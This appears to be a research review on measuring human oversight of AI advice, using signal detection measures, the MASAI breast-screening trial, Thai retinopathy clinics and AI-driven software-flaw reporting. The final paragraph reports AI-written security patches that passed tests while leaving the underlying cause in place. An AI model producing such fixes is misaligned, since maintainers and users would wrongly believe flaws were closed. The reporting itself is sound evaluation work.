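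A less accurate person whose errors differ from the AI's may add more to the team than a more accurate person who makes the same errors as the AI. An evaluator can't tell how much the errors overlap from the person's and the AI's separate hit and false-alarm rates. The evaluator needs independent answers from both on the same cases to count how many of the AI's errors the person also made.

### The person as a detector of AI errors

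Signal detection theory can also describe how well a person judges the AI's answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee an AI and have to detect its inaccurate or unfair outputs. In the version used here, accepting correct advice is a hit, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, or over-reliance. "Reliance" here covers alarms as well as silences, so it is broader than Meyer's use of the word.

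The radiologist's four rates in the running example already contain this information.

| AI's answer | Correct? | Radiologist accepts it | Error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a target | Yes | 95% of 90 | Under-reliance: 5% |
| Alarm on a harmless case | No | 32% of 495 | Over-reliance: 32% |
| Silence on a harmless case | Yes | 98.3% of 9,405 | Under-reliance: 1.7% |
| Silence on a target | No | 50% of 10 | Over-reliance: 50% |

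An average over alarms and silences can hide serious over-reliance on the silences. The radiologist accepts 32% of the AI's wrong answers overall, but 495 of the 505 wrong answers are false alarms. The 32% would barely change if the radiologist accepted all 10 misses, so an evaluator should report over-reliance on alarms and on silences separately.

An AI's outcome table counts its wrong answers but doesn't measure how easily a person can recognise them. Suppose two AIs have identical scores, each with 90 hits and 495 false alarms, and a radiologist confirms 95% of the true alarms from each. The first AI's false alarms are mostly on surgical clips, which the radiologist recognises, so the radiologist accepts only 5% of them, or about 25. The second AI's false alarms look like tumours, and the radiologist accepts 60% of them, or 297. The radiologist's d′ for telling true alarms from false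 ones is 3.29 with the first AI and 1.39 with the second.

The same AI can also have different results with different people. A specialist may recognise errors that a trainee accepts, even though the AI's counts are the same for both. An evaluator therefore has to observe the people who will use the AI to measure how well they recognise its errors.

Researchers define hits differently, and the definition can reverse the sign of c. Peh and colleagues count correcting an AI error as a hit, so someone who accepts nearly all of the AI's work has a positive c. The same person would have a negative c if accepting correct advice were the hit. Readers need to check which definition each paper uses before comparing values of c across papers.

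### What the 2026 frameworks measure

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) gives formulas for calculating such measures from a log of the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the time of each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted advice at the right times. Both papers help show that "over-reliance" has more than one meaning.

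Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and can then change their own. The person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Cases | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

One approach counts every case. Lee's "accept-on-wrong" rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that match the person's final answer, and "reject-on-correct" is the share of the AI's right answers that do not match it. The other counts only the cases where the AI could have changed the result because either the AI or the person was right, but not both.

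| | All cases | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | (20 − 8)/80 = 15% | (20 − 8)/20 = 60% |
| Over-reliance | (10 + 2)/20 = 60% | 2/10 = 20% |

In 10 cases, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the AI's advice did not cause it. This is why the first column alone suggests that the person trusts the AI too much, while the second suggests the opposite.

Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments used the first approach, 10 used the second, and 2 used another scheme. Two experiments can therefore report very different over-reliance even if people behaved the same way. The measure based on disagreements is better for studying how a person handles advice, while the measure based on all cases is more useful for finding out how many of the AI's errors get past the person, whatever the cause.

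Lee also defines the "reliance slope", the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. A higher slope is supposed to mean that the person is better at accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. In this example it is 85% − 60%, or 25 percentage points. But the person's first answers already matched 75% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so ignoring the AI completely would also have given a slope of 25 points. The slope partly measures the person's own ability at the task, so an evaluator should compare it with the slope of the person's first answers.

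Two of Lee's other measures are easier to interpret. "Team gain" compares the team's final accuracy (76%) with that of the person's first answers (70%) and that of the AI (80%). The person did better with the AI's help, but worse than the AI alone. "Regret" is the share of cases in which the final answer was wrong although either the person or the AI had been right. Here it is 14%, from 12 correct AI answers the person rejected and 2 wrong ones they adopted. Lee treats zero regret as a reference point, not a realistic target, because nobody can always know which of the two is right.

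Lee's "intervention latency" is the average time from the AI's answer to the person's decision to confirm or override it. For the security analyst in the earlier example, it is 220 seconds. Lee takes it as a sign of hesitation, but the analyst had not opened the alarm for the first 100 of those seconds. Logging when people open each alarm would separate the time before they open it from the time they spend checking it.

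Most of these measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In many workplaces the alarm comes first, so there is no unaided answer to record. Asking for one may also change people's behaviour, because someone who has committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used people without expertise in the task and 7 used a simulated AI. Lee's framework is a proposal, presented without an experiment.

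Peh and colleagues add a check on whether a team's score gives any information about the person. In their model, someone who can't do the human part of a task submits the AI's answer. If F is the chance that a person can do the human part and g is the chance that the AI's answer passes on its own, the person passes with probability g + (1 − g)F. When g is 0.8, a person with an even chance of doing the human part passes 90% of the time, and a person with no relevant skill passes 80%.

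If g is 0.5, a question of average difficulty for the person provides a third as much information about them as one the AI cannot pass, so the test would need three times as many questions to be equally precise. In simulations, Peh and colleagues gave a current model drafts containing errors, along with the source material, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A person could therefore pass a test of this kind of checking by asking the AI to do it. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test based on these ideas, and they have not yet reported results from real candidates.

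### Collecting the answers independently

If people are poor at judging AI advice, a team can use a procedure that doesn't require them to judge it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied one in which a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. The team accepts the answer if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

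For yes-or-no questions, this is a majority vote of two people and the AI. If both people have accuracy p, the AI has accuracy q and all errors are independent, the team's accuracy is:

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second and third cover cases where only the first person or only the AI is right, and the second person agrees with the one who is right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the team is right 82.6% of the time.

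Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had given without the AI.

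The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It had the higher hit rate in every dataset but the higher correct-rejection rate in only half of them. When targets are rare, a small fall in the correct-rejection rate can add many false alarms.

The two procedures differ only in how they settle disagreements, which made up about a third of cases.

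| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Right result when the person sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Right result when a second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice accepted it 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 20% of the time when it disagreed with them and was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.43, which means people could hardly tell good advice from bad, and a c of 0.63, which means they were reluctant to change their answers in either case.

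The second person's 47% accuracy also shows how much human and AI errors overlap. In these cases the first person had been right and the AI wrong, and the second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, still gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. If the errors had been independent, people who are right 70% of the time would have been right in 70% of these cases.

The tie-breaker produced a right answer in about 21 of every 34 disagreements (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), compared with 17.5 when people saw the advice. Always taking the AI's answer would have been simpler and also right in 21. On these rounded averages, the tie-breaker mostly recovered accuracy that people had lost by rejecting the AI, and did not do noticeably better than the AI alone. Results varied by dataset, and there may be legal or ethical reasons to require a person's agreement.

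Berger and colleagues used d′ and c to diagnose why advice fell short in each dataset. For hotel reviews, the AI detected fakes with 87% accuracy and people with 51%, so people would have done much better just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. Accepting more or less advice would not have helped, and only a large improvement in telling right advice from wrong would have made up the shortfall.

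Explanations from the AI did not reliably provide that improvement. Among 16 versions of the advice that came with an explanation or similar support, the independent procedure was still more accurate in 11, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. Those last 3 were all in the hotel-review task, where a tie-breaker is little better than chance.

The choice of tie-breaker matters in other tasks too. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, being paired with a top performer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points compared with AI advice, while being paired with a poor performer lowered it by 1 to 3.3 points. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the most skilled people for breaking ties.

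The procedure also takes more work, because the tie-breaker had to examine 22% to 49% of cases. With the example AI and two radiologists like the one above, it would produce about 93 hits and 188 false alarms if errors were independent. But the first radiologist would have to read all 10,000 cases and the second about 1,400. At two minutes per case, this would take 380 hours, compared with 19.5 hours for checking only the AI's alarms.

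### Confidence that shows when the AI is wrong

An AI can also make its errors easier to detect by giving a confidence score with each answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures how informative these scores are by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5 the scores are useless, and at 1 they separate right from wrong answers perfectly. The calculation is the same as for the area under the ROC curve, but it compares right answers with wrong ones instead of targets with non-targets.

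Confidence scores can be informative without being accurate as percentages. An AI that gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one is overconfident when it is wrong, but a person who learns the pattern can tell which answers to ignore.

A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful. Suppose a person is right on 75% of questions. AI A is right on 65 of the 68 questions where it is confident and 5 of the 32 where it is unsure, or 70 of 100 overall. If the person takes A's answer when it is confident and their own otherwise, they get 65 + 0.75 × 32, or 89, right. AI B is right on 80 questions but always equally confident, so without other clues the person can do no better than accept all its answers and get 80.

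This advantage depends on the person doing well on the questions that A finds hard. If the person is right on only half of those 32 questions, the total falls to 81, almost the same as with B. Li and Steyvers's mathematical model leaves out this overlap. It also assumes that people know how reliable each confidence level is and always choose the answer more likely to be right, so it gives an upper limit on how well people can do.

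They then tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations and decided which of four colours had the most dots. Participants answered first, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs, and could then change their own answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials.

| AI's accuracy | How informative its confidence was | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
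|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among AIs with the same accuracy, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the confidence scores became more informative. The AI that was 55% accurate also helped people significantly more than the first three AIs, although all three were more accurate.

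People used the best confidence scores quite well. If a person who is right 57% of the time always knew when the 55% accurate AI was wrong, they would be right on 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or 81%, of trials. These participants reached 78%. But the experimenters generated the scores artificially, and few real AIs are likely to have a value of 0.99. More accurate AIs also tend to have more informative confidence, so teams won't often have to choose between the two. Their correlation was 0.84 among the language models that Li and Steyvers examined on one reading test.

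Bartlett and McCarley's participants, in contrast, seem to have ignored the aid's strength ratings. People who saw the ratings gained no more than people who saw only the colour, even though the ratings were informative (about 0.90 on Li and Steyvers's measure). One difference between the studies is that Bartlett and McCarley showed the ratings as numbers such as 2.14, with little explanation, while Li and Steyvers used a scale from 0 to 100 on which participants also rated themselves.

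There was also less to gain from the ratings. The colour aid was right 93% of the time and people alone were right about 84% of the time, so they rarely had good reason to overrule it. Ideal use of its yes-or-no answers would have made people right about 95% of the time, and ideal use of the ratings would have raised this to only about 96%. Li and Steyvers's AIs were wrong on at least a third of trials, so knowing when to ignore their advice mattered much more.

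## What AI scores predicted in screening, clinics and software security

Many of the experiments described so far used simulated AIs, scripted errors or answers that researchers combined afterwards. In breast screening, eye clinics and software security, people have used real AI systems in their ordinary work, so evaluators can check whether the AI's own scores predicted the team's results.

### How the MASAI trial used its AI

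In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported mammography screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

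In the standard arm, two radiologists read each scan, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other arm, a commercial AI called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The radiologists read each scan without these marks before turning them on, but they could see the risk score throughout (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). They had instructions to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong.

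| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Hits (cancers found at screening) | 338 | 262 |
| Misses (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Correct rejections | 51,851 | 51,752 |
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Correct-rejection rate (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

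The hits, false alarms and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The misses come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the correct rejections are calculated by subtraction.

These are all team scores. Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back, so 80.5% is the hit rate of radiologists working with AI, and 73.8% is the hit rate of two radiologists working together. The teams with AI found a larger share of the cancers at the same false-alarm rate, so they were better at telling women with cancer from women without it. Their d′ was about 3.04, compared with 2.82 for the standard teams.

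### How two years of follow-up reveal misses

Doctors can't biopsy every woman whose scan looks normal, so misses at first look just like correct rejections. The researchers therefore waited to see who developed cancer. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

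It makes sense to count interval cancers against a screening programme, since the programme failed to find them, but a better reader could not have caught them all. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists sorted the previous scans of 429 women with interval cancer into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. Lång's 2023 paper reports that in such reviews about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the earlier scan. Many of the others may have been invisible then or may have grown later.

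Follow-up can also fail to reveal misses. If everyone overlooks a slow-growing tumour and it causes no symptoms for two years, the case counts as a correct rejection.

This probably affected the comparison in MASAI. Random assignment should give both arms about the same number of cancers, but after two years doctors had found 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the standard arm. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the teams with AI found some slow-growing tumours early, while similar tumours in the standard arm had not yet been found.

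Suppose 64 of the AI arm's hits were tumours of this kind. Without them, its hit rate would be 274/356, or 77%, and its advantage over the standard arm would be about half as large. Whether those 64 hits helped anyone depends on how dangerous the tumours would have become. The results from Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But some of the women may have had treatment they didn't need.

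Hit rates from studies with different follow-up periods are hard to compare for the same reason. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which evaluated Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months. The first radiologist to read each scan had a hit rate of 43.7%, and the AI had 54.1%. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain all of the gap between British and Swedish radiologists, because the longer British follow-up gave more cancers time to appear and the British figure is for one reader instead of two.

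### What the non-inferiority result shows

The MASAI researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, given how much reading it might save. The trial would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it stayed below 1.20. It passed narrowly, with a ratio of 0.88 and an interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

This is good evidence that reading with AI does not cause many more interval cancers, but it does not show that AI reduces them. The confidence interval runs from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.3 more. Lund University announced the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The headline matches the counts (82 with AI against 93 without), but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

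The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the trial was not designed to test them. The differences would be important if real, because large tumours are harder to treat. Deaths from breast cancer were not among the trial's planned outcomes.

The difference in hit rate was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but the difference in misses was not, because the hit rate also depends on the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Someone who reads only the hit rates could therefore think the benefit is larger than the interval cancers justify.

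### What the 44% cut in workload measured

Hernström and colleagues had already reported that the AI reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.2%. Workload here means the number of readings, including those at meetings where two radiologists discuss a difficult scan. Readings averaged 1.15 per woman with AI and 2.07 without it.

In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour; they did not time the readings. A radiologist who reads alone and also checks the AI's marks might well be slower. But each reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving, so the AI almost certainly saved time.

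At 50 readings an hour, the teams with AI read for about 3.6 hours per cancer found, compared with 8.4 hours for the standard teams. These figures exclude the examinations of women who were called back, which were about as common in both arms.

### What Transpara's own scores would have predicted

A hospital that knew only how the AI scored scans could have predicted some of these results much better than others.

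| | Estimate from the AI's scores | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in readings | 45% | 44% |
| Women flagged by the AI, or called back by the team | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Change in interval cancers | Up to 45% fewer | 12% fewer (from 35% fewer to 18% more) |

The workload was easy to predict because the developers had set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would get a 10. That means an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

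The number of false alarms depended on the radiologists. In the interim analysis, the AI gave 2,875 women a score of 10, and the team found cancer in 208 of them. If the hospital had called back all 2,875, only 7% would have had cancer. The radiologists called back 416 of them, and half had cancer. The radiologists were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong, but even in that group they called back only 39%.

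The estimate for interval cancers comes from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a study of past scans. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. If radiologists had acted on all of those scores, interval cancers would have fallen by 45%, which is outside the range compatible with the trial. A high score doesn't help much if the radiologist sees nothing on the scan to justify calling the woman back.

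The same study found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. A hospital that tested the upgrade on cancers its radiologists had already found would think the AI had improved, but might still miss as many cancers as before.

The radiologists may also have changed during the trial, although the AI did not. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 20% more cancers in the AI arm. Subtracting those counts from the final ones suggests that it found about 57% more among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the AI better or come to trust it more. The later group had only 153 cancers, so the rise could also be due to chance. If learning caused the rise, no test of the AI alone could have predicted it.

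### Computer-aided mammography before modern AI

Older computer-aided detection software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The marks seemed like they could only help, because a radiologist who had already read the scan might learn from a good mark and could ignore a bad one.

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which contained cancer, along with the output of software that marks suspected cancers. The software had got half of the cancers wrong, far more than it would in normal use. These readers had a lower average hit rate than 19 others who read the same mammograms without the software, and the difference was largest for cancers it had failed to mark. They seem to have over-relied on the software by taking the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

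That experiment compared different readers on an unusually difficult set, so it cannot show whether the software did harm overall. In 2013, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, and found that the effect depended on the reader. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised the hit rate on fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered the hit rate on difficult cancers by 14.5 points. From the software's hits and misses alone, one would have predicted a small benefit for the average reader, but not that the best readers would get worse at detecting difficult cancers.

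Lång and colleagues cite a study of regular screening in which detection of cancers confined to the ducts or lobules rose by 34% after clinics introduced the software, without a matching rise in detection of invasive cancers. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and they conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

MASAI avoided some of these problems. Its AI was more accurate and marked only about 30% of scans, and radiologists looked at each scan before they saw any marks. The researchers also wanted the risk score to influence the radiologists, and expected it to make them more cautious about calling women back when the score was low and more willing when it was high, much as the two-threshold method recommends.

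Lång and colleagues argue that access to the AI did not seem to cause harmful over-reliance, because the false-alarm rate stayed the same. But an unchanged false-alarm rate is evidence only against over-reliance on the AI's alarms. A radiologist who relaxed too much on low-scoring scans would make fewer false alarms and more misses. The interval cancers are a better check, and they are fairly reassuring, at least for this trial's 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once people believe the AI is safe.

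### The eye clinics in Thailand

Google's AI for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had hit and correct-rejection rates above 90% in tests on stored photographs. It could give an answer within minutes, while patients in Thailand often waited weeks for a specialist to look at their photographs. These results would have predicted faster screening with few errors.

Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the AI in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, so some photographs were too dim or blurred for the AI to grade. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Patients whose photographs it rejected might have to travel to a specialist, and some nurses discouraged people from joining the study because they expected unnecessary trips. Uploading was also slow, and when one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, the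 nurses could screen only about half as many patients as usual.

The table of four outcomes leaves out cases where the AI gives no answer. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic, 100 of them have the disease, and the AI cannot grade the photographs of 21% of patients. With a hit rate of 90% on the rest, it makes 71 hits and 8 misses, and 21 people with the disease get no answer. If nobody follows them up, the clinic finds 71% of the disease. If every ungraded patient sees a specialist who makes no mistakes, the clinic finds 92%, but 189 healthy people are referred too. Test scores based only on gradable photographs are the same in both cases.

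The Thai system graded most of the images, so writers who call it unusable, as many do, are overstating the problem a little. A later Thai study suggests that the problems were not permanent. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that the AI had a hit rate of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease and a correct-rejection rate of 95.4% in live screening of more than 7,600 patients. The laboratory scores therefore held up reasonably well for the photographs the AI could read. The earlier tests did not cover how many photographs it would be able to read or what would happen to the other patients.

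An AI that did well on past data can still need adjustment when it is deployed. Google's breast-screening AI did well on 115,973 past British mammograms, but the researchers had to reset its alarm threshold after connecting it to 12 working sites, because the new scans differed from the old ones. They caught the problem because the AI's answers did not yet affect anyone's care.

### Software flaws and the queue for fixes

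In software security, AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let security researchers and companies look for flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, along with a ledger that lists each flaw it has reported or plans to report. This table gives the dashboard's figures for 2 November.

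| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a critical review of the ledger. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 not yet reported to anyone (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine). The remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn. Poireault describes the 5,276 active entries as validated, but more than 3,000 of the reports had gone out without an independent check.

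The review and the dashboard also give different counts of the flaws maintainers have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them and found that maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, while 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of what the maintainers have done, but it is still only 12% of the 5,087 reports.

The backlog has grown quickly. In May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, leaving 1,499, according to counts quoted by Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list. By November, 4,458 were unfixed. On average, about 150 new reports arrived each week and maintainers fixed about 23 flaws. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived, assuming all the reports were real.

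An average repair time can hide how many flaws remain unfixed. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, an article from the project's early months, reports that serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, but if the 455 unfixed flaws are included, the median repair time was still unknown because fewer than half had been fixed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

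### What the 94% true-positive rate leaves out

Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which is a positive predictive value in this report's terms. It covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms have reviewed. The AI's hit rate is unknown because nobody has a list of all the flaws in these programs.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines true positives broadly, including duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers could not normally reach the affected code. This is a fair way to measure whether the AI finds real bugs, but it is less useful for judging whether a maintainer should spend time on one.

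Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 of them by early November. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were real but of low severity and 9 were still undecided. Between 18% and 44% of the 34 were therefore true alarms.

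The difference from 94.2% has several possible causes. VulnCheck links the curl reports to Anthropic's newer scanning service, which lets maintainers request reports and do the checking themselves. Stenberg counted only vulnerabilities as true, while the security firms' figure includes bugs that a maintainer might not want to fix. Curl is also only one project, so its results may not be typical.

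Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the rise suggests that it had been overcounting its findings. VulnCheck goes too far when it takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while the reports wait. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the AI and VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities.

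### What a hit is worth before anyone acts on it

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Until then, a report may help a maintainer plan or warn people, but it takes time to check. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of fixes is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives, although fixes take longer to appear.

When maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, extra hits add little unless they are more serious than the ones already waiting. An analysis that Cornelißen cites found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Claude's severity ratings would therefore be little help to a maintainer choosing ten reports out of a hundred.

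The same kind of AI can be much more useful to an organisation that has staff to act on its findings. Anthropic reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, put more than five times as many fixes as usual into one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen also runs a small AI search for flaws that checks every finding before reporting it and includes a demonstration of the problem. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic and Cornelißen are describing their own projects, but both accounts fit the idea that the amount of checking and repair work matters more than the number of flaws found.

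The harm prevented by the fixes is harder to measure. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with discovering 442 publicly catalogued flaws and found that attackers had used only two of them. It takes this as evidence that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But attackers might have ignored the others because maintainers fixed them first, in which case the low number would mean that the fixes worked. Determining which explanation is right would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that stayed unfixed.

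AI could also write the fixes, but this may just move the checking to a later stage. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from OpenAI and Anthropic to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a team that counted those patches as fixes would have overestimated how many flaws it had closed. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since.
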